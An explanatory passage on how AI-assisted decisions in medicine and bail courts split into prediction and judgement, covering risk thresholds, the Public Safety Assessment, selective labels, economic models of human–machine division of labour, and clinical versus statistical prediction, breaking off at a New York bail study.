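# Prediction and judgement in AI-assisted decisions in medicine and criminal justice

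## How a decision splits into a prediction and a judgement

In medicine and criminal justice, AI-assisted decision-making usually means that software estimates something a doctor or judge does not know, and the doctor or judge then decides what to do about it. The unknown may be a present fact (is the shadow on this scan a tumour?) or a future event (will this defendant come back for trial?). The software ranges from points-based checklists that can be completed by hand to large language models, which learn from text and answer in ordinary prose. American courts use one such checklist, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), hundreds of thousands of times a year, and Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah have adopted it statewide, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment* by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), the initiative that supplies guidance and training for the tool.

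Economists who study AI split such a decision into a prediction and a judgement. Prediction is estimating how likely something unknown is. Judgement is working out how good or bad each outcome of each possible action would be. As they use it, "judgement" doesn't imply wisdom or accuracy. A doctor who puts a patient's chance of a heart attack at 3% has made a prediction. She makes a judgement when she decides that sending home one patient with a heart attack is as bad as admitting fifty people who are fine.

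People disagree about who should do each part. Some would have machines predict and people judge, some would let algorithms decide more cases outright, and others want a person in charge of the whole decision. Some critics also doubt that the two parts can be separated so neatly.

### Actions, states and payoffs

In a decision under uncertainty, the decision-maker chooses between actions, such as detaining or releasing a defendant, or doing a biopsy or waiting. States are the things that may turn out to be true whatever she does, such as a patient having cancer or not having it. Each state has a probability, and each pairing of an action with a state has a payoff, a value that can be positive or negative. Two actions and two states make four pairings, two of which are mistakes.

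| | Feared state present | Feared state absent |
|---|---|---|
| Act | Correct | False positive, cost $c_{FP}$ |
| Do not act | False negative, cost $c_{FN}$ | Correct |

Give the correct pairings a cost of zero and let $p$ be the probability that the feared state is present. Acting is a mistake only when the state is absent, so on average it costs $(1-p)\,c_{FP}$. Holding back costs $p\,c_{FN}$. Acting is therefore the better choice when $p\,c_{FN} > (1-p)\,c_{FP}$, which rearranges to

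$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the threshold. It depends only on the ratio of the two harms, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. Someone setting it therefore needs to decide how many needless biopsies are worth accepting to avoid one missed cancer, but not what a missed cancer is worth in money. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) is the classic medical version of this idea. Because a doctor can often order a test first, the paper derives two thresholds, a lower one at which testing becomes worthwhile and a higher one at which treatment should start without waiting for the test.

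A defendant has a 40% risk of committing a new offence if released. A false positive here is the detention of someone who would not have reoffended. One judge thinks a wrongful detention is half as bad as a missed offence, so $c_{FP}$ is 1, $c_{FN}$ is 2, and her threshold is 1/3, or 33%. The defendant's risk is above it, so she detains him. The expected harm is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 if she detains him and 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 if she releases him. A second judge thinks a wrongful detention is twice as bad as a missed offence, so his threshold is 2/3, or 67%, and he releases the same defendant. The judges agree about the risk, so a better risk tool would lead them to the same decision only if it moved the estimate below 33% or above 67%.

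Doctors seldom put a number on how much worse one error is than another, but they can say how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) uses that answer to calculate the risk threshold for biopsy. A urologist who would do at most 20 biopsies to find one high-grade prostate cancer accepts 19 needless ones. He therefore treats a missed cancer as 19 times as bad as a needless biopsy, and his threshold is 1/(1+19), or 5%. A urologist who would do at most 10 has a threshold of 10%. The paper includes one urologist's reasons for keeping the threshold between 5% and 20%. He would not go lower because biopsy causes infection in around 4% of men, and he thinks the risk of cancer ought to exceed the risk of infection. He would not go higher because he cannot imagine many patients refusing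 a biopsy once their risk passes 20%. A threshold of 15% might be reasonable for older patients or people who dislike medical procedures.

The same ratio determines whether a test is worth using. Vickers and colleagues imagine 100 men with a suspicious blood result, 25 of whom have high-grade cancer. Biopsying everyone finds all 25 cancers but means 75 needless biopsies. With a new marker, doctors would biopsy only 72 men, finding 22 cancers and doing 50 needless biopsies. The marker therefore spares 25 men a needless biopsy but misses three cancers. At a 5% threshold, those three missed cancers weigh as much as 57 needless biopsies, so using the marker does more harm than good. At 20%, they weigh as much as 12, so using it does more good than harm. The two strategies break even at about 11%. The marker's accuracy is the same at every threshold, so no accuracy statistic could have shown whether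 to use it.

Real models behave the same way. *Development and external multicenter validation of a multimodal nomogram* describes a model that combines magnetic resonance imaging with blood results to predict significant prostate cancer, and compares it with a fixed cut-off. The study reports 44 fewer biopsies and no additional missed cancers at a 25% threshold, and 65 fewer biopsies and six additional missed cancers at 30%. Raising the threshold from 25% to 30% therefore avoids 21 more biopsies, of which 15 were needless and six would have found cancer. That is two and a half needless biopsies avoided for each cancer missed, so the urologist who would do 20 biopsies to find one cancer should prefer the 25% threshold.

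A threshold depends on facts as well as values, including how well the action works. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, give the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth and causes a serious side effect in 1% of the people who take it. If the two harms are equally bad, the threshold for taking the drug is a 10% risk of a heart attack, since a tenth of 10% is 1%. If the drug instead cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5% without any change in values.

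The rule also requires the predicted risks themselves to be accurate, not just to rank patients in the right order. Vickers and colleagues give the example of dividing every predicted risk by ten. The model would still rank patients exactly as well as before, but a man with a predicted risk of 40% would now have one of 4% and would not get a biopsy.

### From a score to a recommendation

A risk score is a prediction reported as a number or a band, with no instruction attached. A recommendation is a proposed action, made by applying a rule or threshold to a prediction. The two often appear on the same page and are easy to confuse. The difference is clear in the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) because its scoring method and the rules for turning scores into recommendations are both public.

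Researchers built the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 American jurisdictions. It estimates the chances of a missed court date, a new arrest and a new violent arrest from nine factors, all related to age, the current charge, criminal history and past court attendance. APPR's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists the points for each factor.

| Factor | Missed court | New arrest | New violent arrest |
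|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Current offence is violent | – | – | 2 (3 if aged 20 or younger) |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 1 for any conviction | 1 | 1 for any conviction |
| Prior felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
| Prior violent conviction | – | 1 (2 if three or more) | 1 (2 if three or more) |
| Missed court in past two years | 2 (4 if twice or more) | 1 (2 if twice or more) | – |
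| Missed court before that | 1 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | – | 2 | – |

The points for predicting a missed court date and a new arrest are each converted to a scale from 1 to 6. The points for predicting a new violent arrest are converted to a yes-or-no flag, which is "yes" at four points or more. Take a man of 30 on a non-violent charge who has another case pending, one misdemeanour conviction and one missed court date last year. For a missed court date, those three facts give him 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 points, in that order, which converts to a score of 4. For a new arrest, they give him 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 points, which also converts to a 4. He has two points for a new violent arrest, so he isn't flagged. If he were 22, he would get two more points for a new arrest, and that score would be 5.

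The threshold rule requires a probability, and neither score of 4 is one. In the data the tool is based on, 73% of people who scored 4 for court attendance turned up, and 68% of people who scored 4 for new arrests had no new arrest. A county that adopts the PSA does not know whether its defendants will match those rates until it has collected some outcome data.

APPR states explicitly that the assessment itself does not recommend release, detention or any conditions. The recommendation for the man of 30 comes from a separate grid, which each jurisdiction draws up for itself. His scores lead to quite different results in three of these grids. Two are from California, Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* and Tuolumne County's matrix (2024), and both print identical success rates beside the scores. The third is the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans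 Public Safety Assessment Model*.

| Place | Level for scores of 4 and 4 | What the level involves |
|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County | 1 of 3 | Statutory conditions and notices of court dates |
| Tuolumne County | 2 of 4 | The same, plus monthly criminal-history checks and any conditions the court adds |
| City of New Orleans | 4 of 5 | Intensive supervision, with two meetings in person a month |

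In New Orleans, he would have had a detention hearing if his new-arrest score had been 6 instead of 4. All three places use the same nine factors and points, but they respond differently to the resulting scores. Some of the difference may come from money and staff, since a county with no pretrial officers can't order meetings with them. Some of it comes from different views about how much supervision a given risk justifies. In APPR's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix*, a local committee fills in the boxes, typically including judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and police. The committee does this with a typical person in mind, so it has weighed the consequences before police arrest the particular defendant.

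APPR prefers to call the result "presumptive" conditions rather than a "recommendation", meaning a starting point from which judges can depart when they know more. It also reserves the grid for people whom a judge has already decided to release, on the ground that detention is a legal question requiring a hearing. Older versions went further, as in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a fixed formula called the decision-making framework combined the three scores with other information to advise either cash bail or a "signature bond", which is release without a deposit. APPR's *Best Practices in Pretrial* (2021) advised replacing that framework and keeping detention and money bail out of the grid altogether. All of these still count as recommendations in the sense defined above, since each applies a rule to a prediction and proposes an action, and a judge who departs from one makes an override.

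Medical tools vary in the same way. A model that reads chest X-rays typically reports a probability for each finding, say 12% for a collapsed lung, and someone at the manufacturer or the hospital sets the probability that triggers an alert. A clinician who sees only the alert is relying on a threshold that someone else chose. A large language model asked what to do about a patient may answer "order a CT scan" without giving a probability or a threshold. The doctor cannot tell from that answer what weight, if any, it gives to missed disease relative to needless scanning.

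### Four ways to divide the work

In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) places the roles an algorithm can play in a decision on a spectrum, from no role to deciding the case.

| Arrangement | Who predicts | Who sets the threshold | Who decides the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | The judge or clinician | The judge or clinician | The judge or clinician |
| Score only | The tool, then the judge or clinician | The judge or clinician | The judge or clinician |
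| Score with recommendation | The tool, then the judge or clinician | Whoever wrote the rule, subject to override | The judge or clinician |
| Automatic rule | The tool | Whoever wrote the rule | Nobody, case by case |

The top three rows look more alike than they are because the same person signs the order in each. Adding a recommendation to a score introduces a second party's view of how bad each kind of error would be. Albright calls a recommendation a "normative mapping from predictions to actions", and the same predictions can support many different recommendations. Kentucky's legislature, for instance, recommended release without money bail for scores below 14 on a scale that ran to 24. A cut-off of 4 would have matched the rate at which judges already granted it.

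Ranking people by risk cannot produce a cut-off for acting. In some settings this hardly matters, because supply fixes the number of people selected. American programmes that allocate housing to homeless people rank applicants by need and work down the list until the homes run out. Bail has no such limit, so judges choose how many people to impose it on as well as which ones. A tool can therefore change the overall rate of detention without changing how people are ranked.

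The line also helps readers interpret the evidence. As Albright points out, studies in which an algorithm outperforms judges mostly compare no tool with an automatic rule. Field studies of courts compare no tool with one of the two middle arrangements. An impressive result from the first kind of study is a poor guide to what will happen when a judge sees the score and can ignore it.

### The outcomes nobody sees

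Checking any of these arrangements requires counting mistakes, and courts can count only some of theirs. A court will eventually learn whether a released defendant came back and whether the police arrested him again, but nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Suppose a judge releases 60 of 100 defendants and detains the other 40. The court can't check whether any of those 40 would have come back or been arrested again.

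| | Would offend if released | Would not offend if released | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 18 (false negatives) | 42 (correct) | 60 |
| Detained | Unknown (correct) | Unknown (false positives) | 40 |

The offence rate among the released is 30%. The true rate for all 100 defendants could be anywhere from 18%, if none of the detained would have offended, to 58%, if all of them would have. If the judge is good at spotting danger, she has detained the riskier people, and a tool trained only on the released will understate the risk of people like those she detained. If she detains on grounds unrelated to risk, 30% may be about right. The court's records do not show which of these is true. The 18 false negatives can be identified individually, but the false positives can't even be counted, although the threshold rule gives weight to both kinds of error.

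The decisions that a risk tool is meant to improve also determine which outcomes are missing from its data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point about bail and extends it to other systems that screen people in or out. One response is to estimate the missing outcomes. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) discusses such methods and notes that identifying which labels are in doubt takes domain expertise. The problem is milder in medicine, where a man who skips his biopsy has no biopsy result, but a cancer may become apparent later.

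Randomising whether the judge sees the tool's output recovers part of the missing information. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) uses an experiment in Dane County in which a judge received the PSA's output for a randomly chosen share of first hearings. The judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, and the outcome is whether the person then misses court or commits a new offence. Cash bail is not quite the same as detention, since some people pay and go home, but the same reasoning applies to the invented example. Suppose that 42 in every 100 defendants are released and stay out of trouble when the judge does not see the tool's output, and 45 when the judge does. Because the cases were divided at random, both groups contain the same share of people who would have stayed out of trouble if released, apart from sampling error.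 The three extra successful releases must therefore be three fewer wrongful detentions, or false positives. The experiment gives this change in false positives but not their total.

That works for comparing a judge with the tool against the same judge without it. It does not work for an automatic rule that no court has used, because the judge detained some of the people the rule would release, so their outcomes after release are missing. For that comparison, Ben-Michael and colleagues can only calculate the best and worst cases consistent with the data. The range tends to be narrow when the judge and the rule mostly agree, and it widens as they disagree more often.

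## The case for a division of labour: machines predict, people judge

Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, three economists at the University of Toronto, think of AI as a fall in the price of prediction. When one input to a decision gets cheaper, the inputs used with it change in value too. In *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2019), they compare this to the arrival of the spreadsheet in the late 1970s. Spreadsheets took over bookkeepers' slow recalculating but made accountants and analysts far more productive. Whether a doctor is more like the bookkeeper or the accountant depends on how much of her work is prediction and how much is judgement.

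Two inputs are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable, and substitutes if it makes the other less valuable. The economists say that prediction and judgement are mostly complements, so human judgement becomes more valuable as prediction gets cheaper, but their models support this only with qualifications.

### Working out what a treatment is worth

Textbook decision theory takes the payoffs as given. In the 2019 chapter, a person has to spend time working out the payoffs separately for each state. She chooses between a safe action, which has the same known payoff in every state, and a risky action, whose payoff in each state is either high or low.

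Suppose a patient has one of two conditions, each equally likely. Standard care is worth 60 in both. A stronger drug is worth 100 if its benefits justify its side effects for her, and 0 if they don't. The drug acts differently in the two conditions, so her doctor has to consider separately for each one whether the benefits justify the side effects. Before doing so, the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that they do in each condition.

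If the doctor doesn't think the case through, the drug is worth 50 on average, so she gives standard care. If an AI then identifies the condition with certainty, the drug is still worth 50 on average, because she still doesn't know whether it is right for this patient. The prediction therefore doesn't change her decision to give standard care.

If thinking were instant, the AI's prediction would be worth 10. With it, the doctor would think about the condition the patient has and prescribe the drug half the time, for an average of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 60 = 80. Without it, she would have to choose a treatment without knowing the condition. The drug would beat standard care only if it was right in both conditions, which happens a quarter of the time, so the average would be 0.25 × 100 + 0.75 × 60 = 70.

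Real thought takes time, and delay is costly. The chapter combines the two into one measure of how easy judgement is:

$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\lambda}{1-(1-\lambda)\delta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the chance of working out the payoff in one period, and $\delta$ is the share of the benefit that remains after a period's delay. If a doctor has an even chance of working out the payoff each day, and each day's delay removes a tenth of the benefit, $\hat\lambda$ is 0.5/0.55, or 0.91. Thinking about one condition multiplies the eventual payoff by $\hat\lambda$. With the AI, the doctor can expect $80\hat\lambda$ if she thinks and 60 if she doesn't. Without it, her three sensible options are to skip the thinking (60), think about one condition and then act ($67.5\hat\lambda$), or think about one condition and, if the drug is right in it, think about the second ($40\hat\lambda^2+30\hat\lambda$).

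| Ease of judgement, $\hat\lambda$ | Best result without AI | Best result with AI | Value of the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 60 | 64 | 4 |
| 0.92 | 62.1 | 73.6 | 11.5 |
| 0.94 | 63.5 | 75.2 | 11.7 |
| 1.00 | 70 | 80 | 10 |

Below 0.75, working out the payoffs takes so long that the doctor never tries, and the AI is worth nothing to her. From 0.75 to about 0.94, prediction and judgement are complements, because the AI is worth more the more easily she can work out the payoffs. Above about 0.94 they are substitutes, because a doctor who thinks that quickly can consider both conditions and will sometimes find that the drug is right either way, so she has less need to know which one the patient has. Agrawal and colleagues describe prediction and judgement as "generally complements, as long as judgment is not too difficult". Their qualification covers the top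 of the table, where judgement is hard, but not the bottom, where it is very easy.

Medicine has far more than two conditions, and an AI will identify only some of them. The chapter assumes that people think about the cases the AI can identify and take the safe action in the rest. If 40 of 100 patients have conditions the AI can identify, and the doctors' $\hat\lambda$ rises from 0.9 to 1, the improvement adds 8 for each of those 40 patients, or 320 in all. If a better AI could identify the conditions of 60 patients, the same improvement would add 480. Greater complexity, meaning more patients with conditions the AI can't tell apart, reduces the value of both the AI and the doctors' thinking.

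### Hidden opportunities and hidden costs

"Judgement" covers several skills, and inexpensive prediction doesn't make them all more valuable. In *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018) distinguish between noticing that a risky action would be better than it looks (a hidden opportunity) and noticing that it would be worse (a hidden cost).

Suppose a judge sees detaining a defendant as the safe action, worth 50. Release is worth 80 if the defendant does not offend and 0 if he does. Half of defendants would offend, so release is worth 40 on average and she detains. Some cases have a hidden opportunity. For example, the defendant may look after a sick parent, which makes a successful release worth 120. Other cases have a hidden cost. The defendant may live next door to the complainant, who would be frightened the whole time even if he did nothing,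 so a successful release is worth only 40.

Without a tool, finding the opportunity leads the judge to release the defendant instead of detaining him, because release is now worth 60 on average (half of 120) and detention is worth 50. Finding the cost doesn't change her decision, since she was going to detain him anyway. With a tool that predicts perfectly who would offend, she releases everyone it clears, so finding an opportunity no longer changes her decision. Finding a cost does, because she can detain a cleared defendant and get 50 instead of 40. The tool clears half of defendants, so this gain of 10 averages 5 across all of them.

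| What the judge finds | Gain without the tool | Gain with a perfect tool |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden opportunity | 10 | 0 |
| Hidden cost | 0 | 5 |

The skills of a judge who was equally good at finding both would be worth less with the tool than without it. The paper gives a general condition for all-round judgement to gain value from prediction. If the safe payoff is $S$ and the risky action's good and bad payoffs are $R$ and $r$, then $S-r$ must be greater than $2(R-S)$, meaning that a bad release must lose more than twice what a good one gains. Here a bad release loses 50 and a good one gains 30, so the condition fails. If an offence on release counted as −15 instead of 0, finding an opportunity without the tool would add only 2.5, and the judge's skills would be worth more with the tool than without it.

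Whether a tool leads to more releases or more detentions also depends on the court's default. If a court released people unless it had a reason not to, a tool would change decisions mainly by flagging people for detention. By the same logic, a judge could then help most by finding good reasons to release some of them.

The 2018 slides for *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* apply the idea to radiology. The safe action is an invasive procedure that identifies a mass for certain, and the risky one is to wait and see whether more symptoms develop. Better image-reading lets doctors wait more often, so the valuable skill becomes recognising the patient for whom waiting is a mistake. She might, for example, be so anxious that six months of uncertainty would be worse for her than a biopsy.

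Two models reach opposite conclusions about what kind of prediction tool suits people with good judgement. A designer can often make a tool answer in more cases by accepting more wrong answers. In the 2018 paper, people who are good at finding hidden costs should prefer the tool that answers more often, provided those costs are large enough, because they can catch some of the cases where acting on the tool's answer would do most damage. In the 2019 chapter, better judgement makes accuracy more valuable relative to how often the tool answers. The models make different assumptions, and a hospital can't settle from theory how often its alerts should fire.

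### Leaving cases to the machine

A judge with a full list of hearings can't think hard about every one. The 2018 paper assumes that as she attends to more kinds of case, she gets worse at finding hidden drawbacks in any of them.

Suppose she has two kinds of case, with ten hidden costs in each. Finding one is worth 30 in domestic violence cases and 4 in shoplifting cases. If she looks closely at only the domestic violence cases, she finds 80% of their hidden costs, for a total of 10 × 0.8 × 30 = 240. If she looks closely at both kinds, she finds 60% of the hidden costs in each, for a total of (10 × 0.6 × 30) + (10 × 0.6 × 4) = 204. She therefore does better to follow the tool on shoplifting, even though looking closely at any single shoplifting case would improve the decision in that case.

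Agrawal and colleagues describe this using a distinction from research on company hierarchies. The judge keeps formal authority over the shoplifting cases because she signs the orders, but the machine has real authority because its prediction determines the outcome. If the mix of cases shifts towards those where judgement matters most, she should focus on fewer kinds of case and leave more kinds to the machine. A better tool might also lead her to leave more to it, depending on how quickly her attention suffers as she spreads it.

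A judge who almost never overrides the tool may be neglecting her job or, on this argument, saving her effort for the cases where it does the most good. We can't tell which from her overall override rate, but it would help to know whether her few overrides fall in the kinds of case where mistakes do the most harm.

### When someone can write the payoffs down

In these models, a machine can take over a decision completely only if someone can describe the payoffs in advance. The 2019 chapter gives the example of self-driving cars, where people can already say what a car should do in each situation. Once the machine can predict the situation, no person has to judge what to do at the time.

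Agrawal and colleagues speculate that the division of labour depends on how common a situation is. People have learned what to do in common situations and can write it down. When a situation is very rare, the machine can't identify it and thinking doesn't help much, so a fixed default works about as well as anything else. People would then be most useful in situations that are unusual but still recognisable. The most complex cases might therefore be easier to automate than moderately complex ones, contrary to the usual assumption that people are better at complex work.

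A radiologist's report mostly gives another doctor probabilities. In the chapter's example, a mass in a man's liver has a 66.6% chance of being benign, a 33.3% chance of being malignant and a 0.1% chance of not being real. For many findings like this, a hospital could write down what to do for a typical patient and, under this theory, automate the decision. It could also write down exceptions, such as skipping the biopsy if the patient would refuse treatment whatever the result, but not exceptions that nobody has thought of yet.

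Bail courts have partly described their payoffs in the grids that turn PSA scores into release conditions. A computer could apply such a grid to typical defendants without a judge. But Calaveras County, Tuolumne County and New Orleans filled in their grids quite differently. People can disagree about payoffs that are easy to describe, and the economists' condition for automation covers only whether someone can describe them.

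The division of labour can also change. Each time a person steps in because of a harm the machine doesn't account for, the machine gets an example to learn from. If a judge regularly detained people who lived next door to the complainant, a developer could eventually add proximity to the complainant to the tool. Agrawal and colleagues name three obstacles: some events are too rare to provide enough examples, some data is unavailable for privacy reasons, and people who expect the machine to replace them have a reason to train it badly.

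In a later paper, *The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind*, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) argue that better tools may make full automation less attractive. They assume that an automatic system loses some value because its designers fixed its judgement beforehand, while a person can adapt to the case. Suppose a doctor with a tool produces a benefit of 80, less 10 for her effort, and an automatic system produces 72, less 1. The automatic system has the higher net benefit, 71 to 70. If a better tool halves the doctor's effort, her net benefit rises to 75, above the system's 71.

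That result depends on the automatic system staying the same while the doctor's tool improves. In a hospital, both would probably run on the same model, so a model that read scans more accurately would improve the automatic system too, and the doctor's advantage could shrink or disappear. The argument is more convincing for improvements that only help someone who is already thinking about the case, such as a clearer display of the patient's history.

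### Who gets the decision

A doctor who diagnoses a patient usually also helps decide the treatment, partly because she knows what is wrong. If a machine supplies the diagnosis, that reason weakens, and the decision could move to someone else. The 2019 chapter raises this possibility for radiologists. Once a machine reads the image, the person best placed to weigh up a biopsy might be a radiologist, a doctor involved later in the patient's care, or someone in a new job that combines radiology and pathology.

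*Power and Prediction*, the economists' 2022 book, applies the same idea to whole organisations. The European's *Harnessing the predictive powers of AI* summarises its argument as a move from catch-all rules to customised decisions, as AI separates prediction from judgement. In *Machine Intelligence and Human Judgment*, published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025) add that wealth and power will increasingly go to people whose judgement is scarce. They expect this in medical diagnostics, where they think AI will amplify the experts. They expect AI to help less skilled workers catch up in call centres, where workers differ mainly in how well they predict the best reply to a customer.

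*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* has a more specific model of a physician, who makes a diagnosis and then has some probability of identifying a treatment for it. With a diagnostic AI, she puts in less effort and still diagnoses more accurately, but the extra accuracy helps only if she can act on it. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hospitals should give such tools first to physicians with the authority and knowledge to treat, and that health systems may need to let more people prescribe.

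Their model of teams is less conclusive. In the model, one specialist is better at spotting what could be improved, another is better at judging how valuable an improvement would be, and talking to each other takes time. As tools improve, differences in technical skill shrink, which tends to move control towards whoever has the better judgement. The time needed to communicate can have the opposite effect. In the one example the paper works through in full, better tools don't change who should be in control. It is therefore reasonable to guess that decision rights will go to whoever has the better judgement in many workplaces, but the model doesn't guarantee this for any particular hospital.

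Software developers can end up with part of the decision too. They can train a model to estimate the plain probability and leave the threshold to the user, or they can build the cost of each error into the training. Suppose a developer counts each missed cancer 19 times as heavily as each needless biopsy, like the urologist with the 5% threshold. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives the formula for what such a model ideally reports when the true probability is $q$:

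$$s(q)=\frac{19q}{19q+(1-q)}$$

A man with a 5% risk gets a score of 50%, and a man with a 10% risk gets 68%. A urologist who acts on any score above 50% is using the developer's 5% threshold, perhaps without knowing it. A urologist who prefers a 10% threshold could in theory use a cut-off of 68%. In practice, developers also add controls that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely, and these can make the scores more alike. If men with risks of 4% and 12% get nearly the same score, the urologist can't separate them by choosing a different threshold.

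Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training a model to predict the plain probability is at least as good as training it to weight errors by their consequences, whatever the user's payoffs. One condition is that the weighting reduces how much the model gains from extra information, and Gans notes that some common weightings may not do this. The result also assumes that users apply the right threshold without effort. If clinicians are too busy or find probabilities too hard to use, building the threshold into the model can be better. The case for leaving judgement with doctors therefore depends partly on how well they handle probabilities.

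### How much of the work is judgement?

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said it was no longer worth training radiologists. His claim makes sense if the job is nearly all prediction. The economists concede much of his point when they describe a radiologist's report as a predictive task, though they leave open who will weigh up what to do next.

One way to measure the share of cases that need judgement is to count those that fall between the lowest and highest thresholds a reasonable person would use. In Vickers and colleagues' example of a urologist, these are the men with a prostate cancer risk between 5% and 20%. A clinic needs more judgement, in this sense, when more of its patients are in that range. Similarly, more of a bail court's defendants fall between the thresholds when its strictest and most lenient judges are further apart.

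There is little direct evidence. Agrawal and colleagues say that few studies measure judgement separately from other skills. They cite an experiment at a university debating competition in which an AI tool helped weaker debaters make their arguments clearer and helped stronger ones with credibility and refutation. They suggest that clarity depends on execution and refutation on judgement. But the experiment wasn't designed to separate the two, and skill at refuting an opponent has little to do with knowing how bad it is to miss a cancer.

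That looseness is a problem for the theory. In the 2019 chapter, judgement means working out payoffs. In the 2018 paper on hidden costs, it includes intuition and analogy, and the economists say they have defined it negatively, as an intervention nobody can describe. By 2025 it includes a physician's ability to identify a treatment. But which drug works for a disease is a matter of fact, which a machine could also predict. If judgement means whatever machines can't yet do, people will by definition always be needed for it, and no observation could count against the theory.

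The theory can be proved wrong if judgement keeps its narrow meaning. Suppose judges receive accurate risk scores but still override them, mainly because they think the risk is wrong. They would then be predicting, which the theory assigns to the machine, and if their overrides led to more mistakes of both kinds, the division of labour would have failed. It would also count against the theory if the same doctor, given the same risk and similar patients, chose differently from one week to the next, because she could hardly be applying payoffs she had worked out.

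Agrawal and colleagues also predict that better image-reading will lead to fewer invasive examinations, which hospitals can check. A rise in biopsies after a hospital adopted an accurate tool would not be enough to refute this, since the tool might be finding cancers that doctors used to miss. But if most of the extra biopsies found no cancer, it would suggest that doctors were not using the better predictions in the way Agrawal and colleagues assume.

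The assumption most open to challenge is that only people can work out payoffs. The 2019 chapter makes it because, at the time, AI could infer what a person values only in some simple experiments. Agrawal still held this view six years later, saying in an interview that only people can weigh values and trade-offs (Euchner and Agrawal, 2025, *The Economics of Artificial Intelligence*). If a language model could state a patient's payoffs as well as her doctor can, the models above would still show why prediction needs judgement, but not why the judgement should come from a person.

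## The case for letting algorithms decide more

Dividing the work so that an algorithm predicts and a person makes the final decision assumes that the person's judgement will help more than it hurts. Psychologists were comparing people with formulas decades before modern AI, and economists have since made similar comparisons in bail courts and emergency departments. Much of this work suggests that discretion, the freedom to depart from a tool's recommendations, makes decisions worse overall, at least on the outcomes the researchers could measure.

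### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a review of studies that compared people's forecasts with those of formulas. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) distinguishes the two methods by how they combine facts. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues at a case conference. In the statistical or mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the facts into a prediction. The term "clinical" applies outside medicine too, so a judge who assesses a defendant informally is using the clinical method, while a doctor who adds up a risk score is using the statistical one.

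Some of the studies Meehl reviewed used linear models to predict, from numbers such as exam scores, how highly a university department would rate its new PhDs. A linear model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Dawes (1979) reports that "proper" linear models, which use the weights that best predict the outcome, consistently beat clinical intuition at this kind of task. He presents evidence that "improper" models, whose weights come from a cruder method, also beat intuition, even when all the weights are equal.

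*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) gives the example of a rule that predicts a couple is happy if they have sex more often than they argue. In the data it describes, 28 of the 30 happy couples had sex more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, so the rule was right about 40 of the 42 couples. The sample is tiny, but the example shows how little information a formula may need. The Public Safety Assessment, which assigns small whole-number points to a handful of factors, is not much more elaborate.

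A crude rule can beat an expert partly because it treats the same facts the same way every time, while an expert may give a missed court date more weight in the morning than in the afternoon. People also seem to be better at gathering information than at combining it, so a formula can do well using facts that people have collected.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies that compared people's predictions about human health and behaviour with mechanical ones. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average, and it was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. In the rest, the two methods were closer or people did better. *Investigating Human + Machine Complementarity for Recidivism Predictions* (2018) reports that the analysis covered 136 studies, and that people and formulas were about equally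 accurate in all three that measured accuracy at predicting reoffending. The average across all fields is therefore weak evidence about courts.

A later experiment also found little difference in accuracy between people and an algorithm. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid recruited 400 people online and showed each of them 50 short descriptions of real defendants. The participants correctly predicted whether a defendant would commit another crime within two years 62% of the time, against 65% for COMPAS, a commercial risk tool that American courts use. But unlike judges, the participants had the advantage of learning after each answer whether it was correct. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, calls this unrealistic and notes that judges also have to make sense of much messier material, such as police reports and victim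 statements.

Even if a formula only matched human judgement, that would be a reason to use it, because it costs almost nothing to apply once built. The older studies have a more serious weakness, which is that they mostly ignored selective labels: nobody sees what a detained defendant would have done if released. They also tended to score human decision-makers on a single outcome when those decision-makers might have had other aims.

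### Lenient and strict judges in New York

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, tried to deal with both problems. They had records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 whose cases reached a bail decision. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict missed court dates from the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race. The model adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors of those before it.

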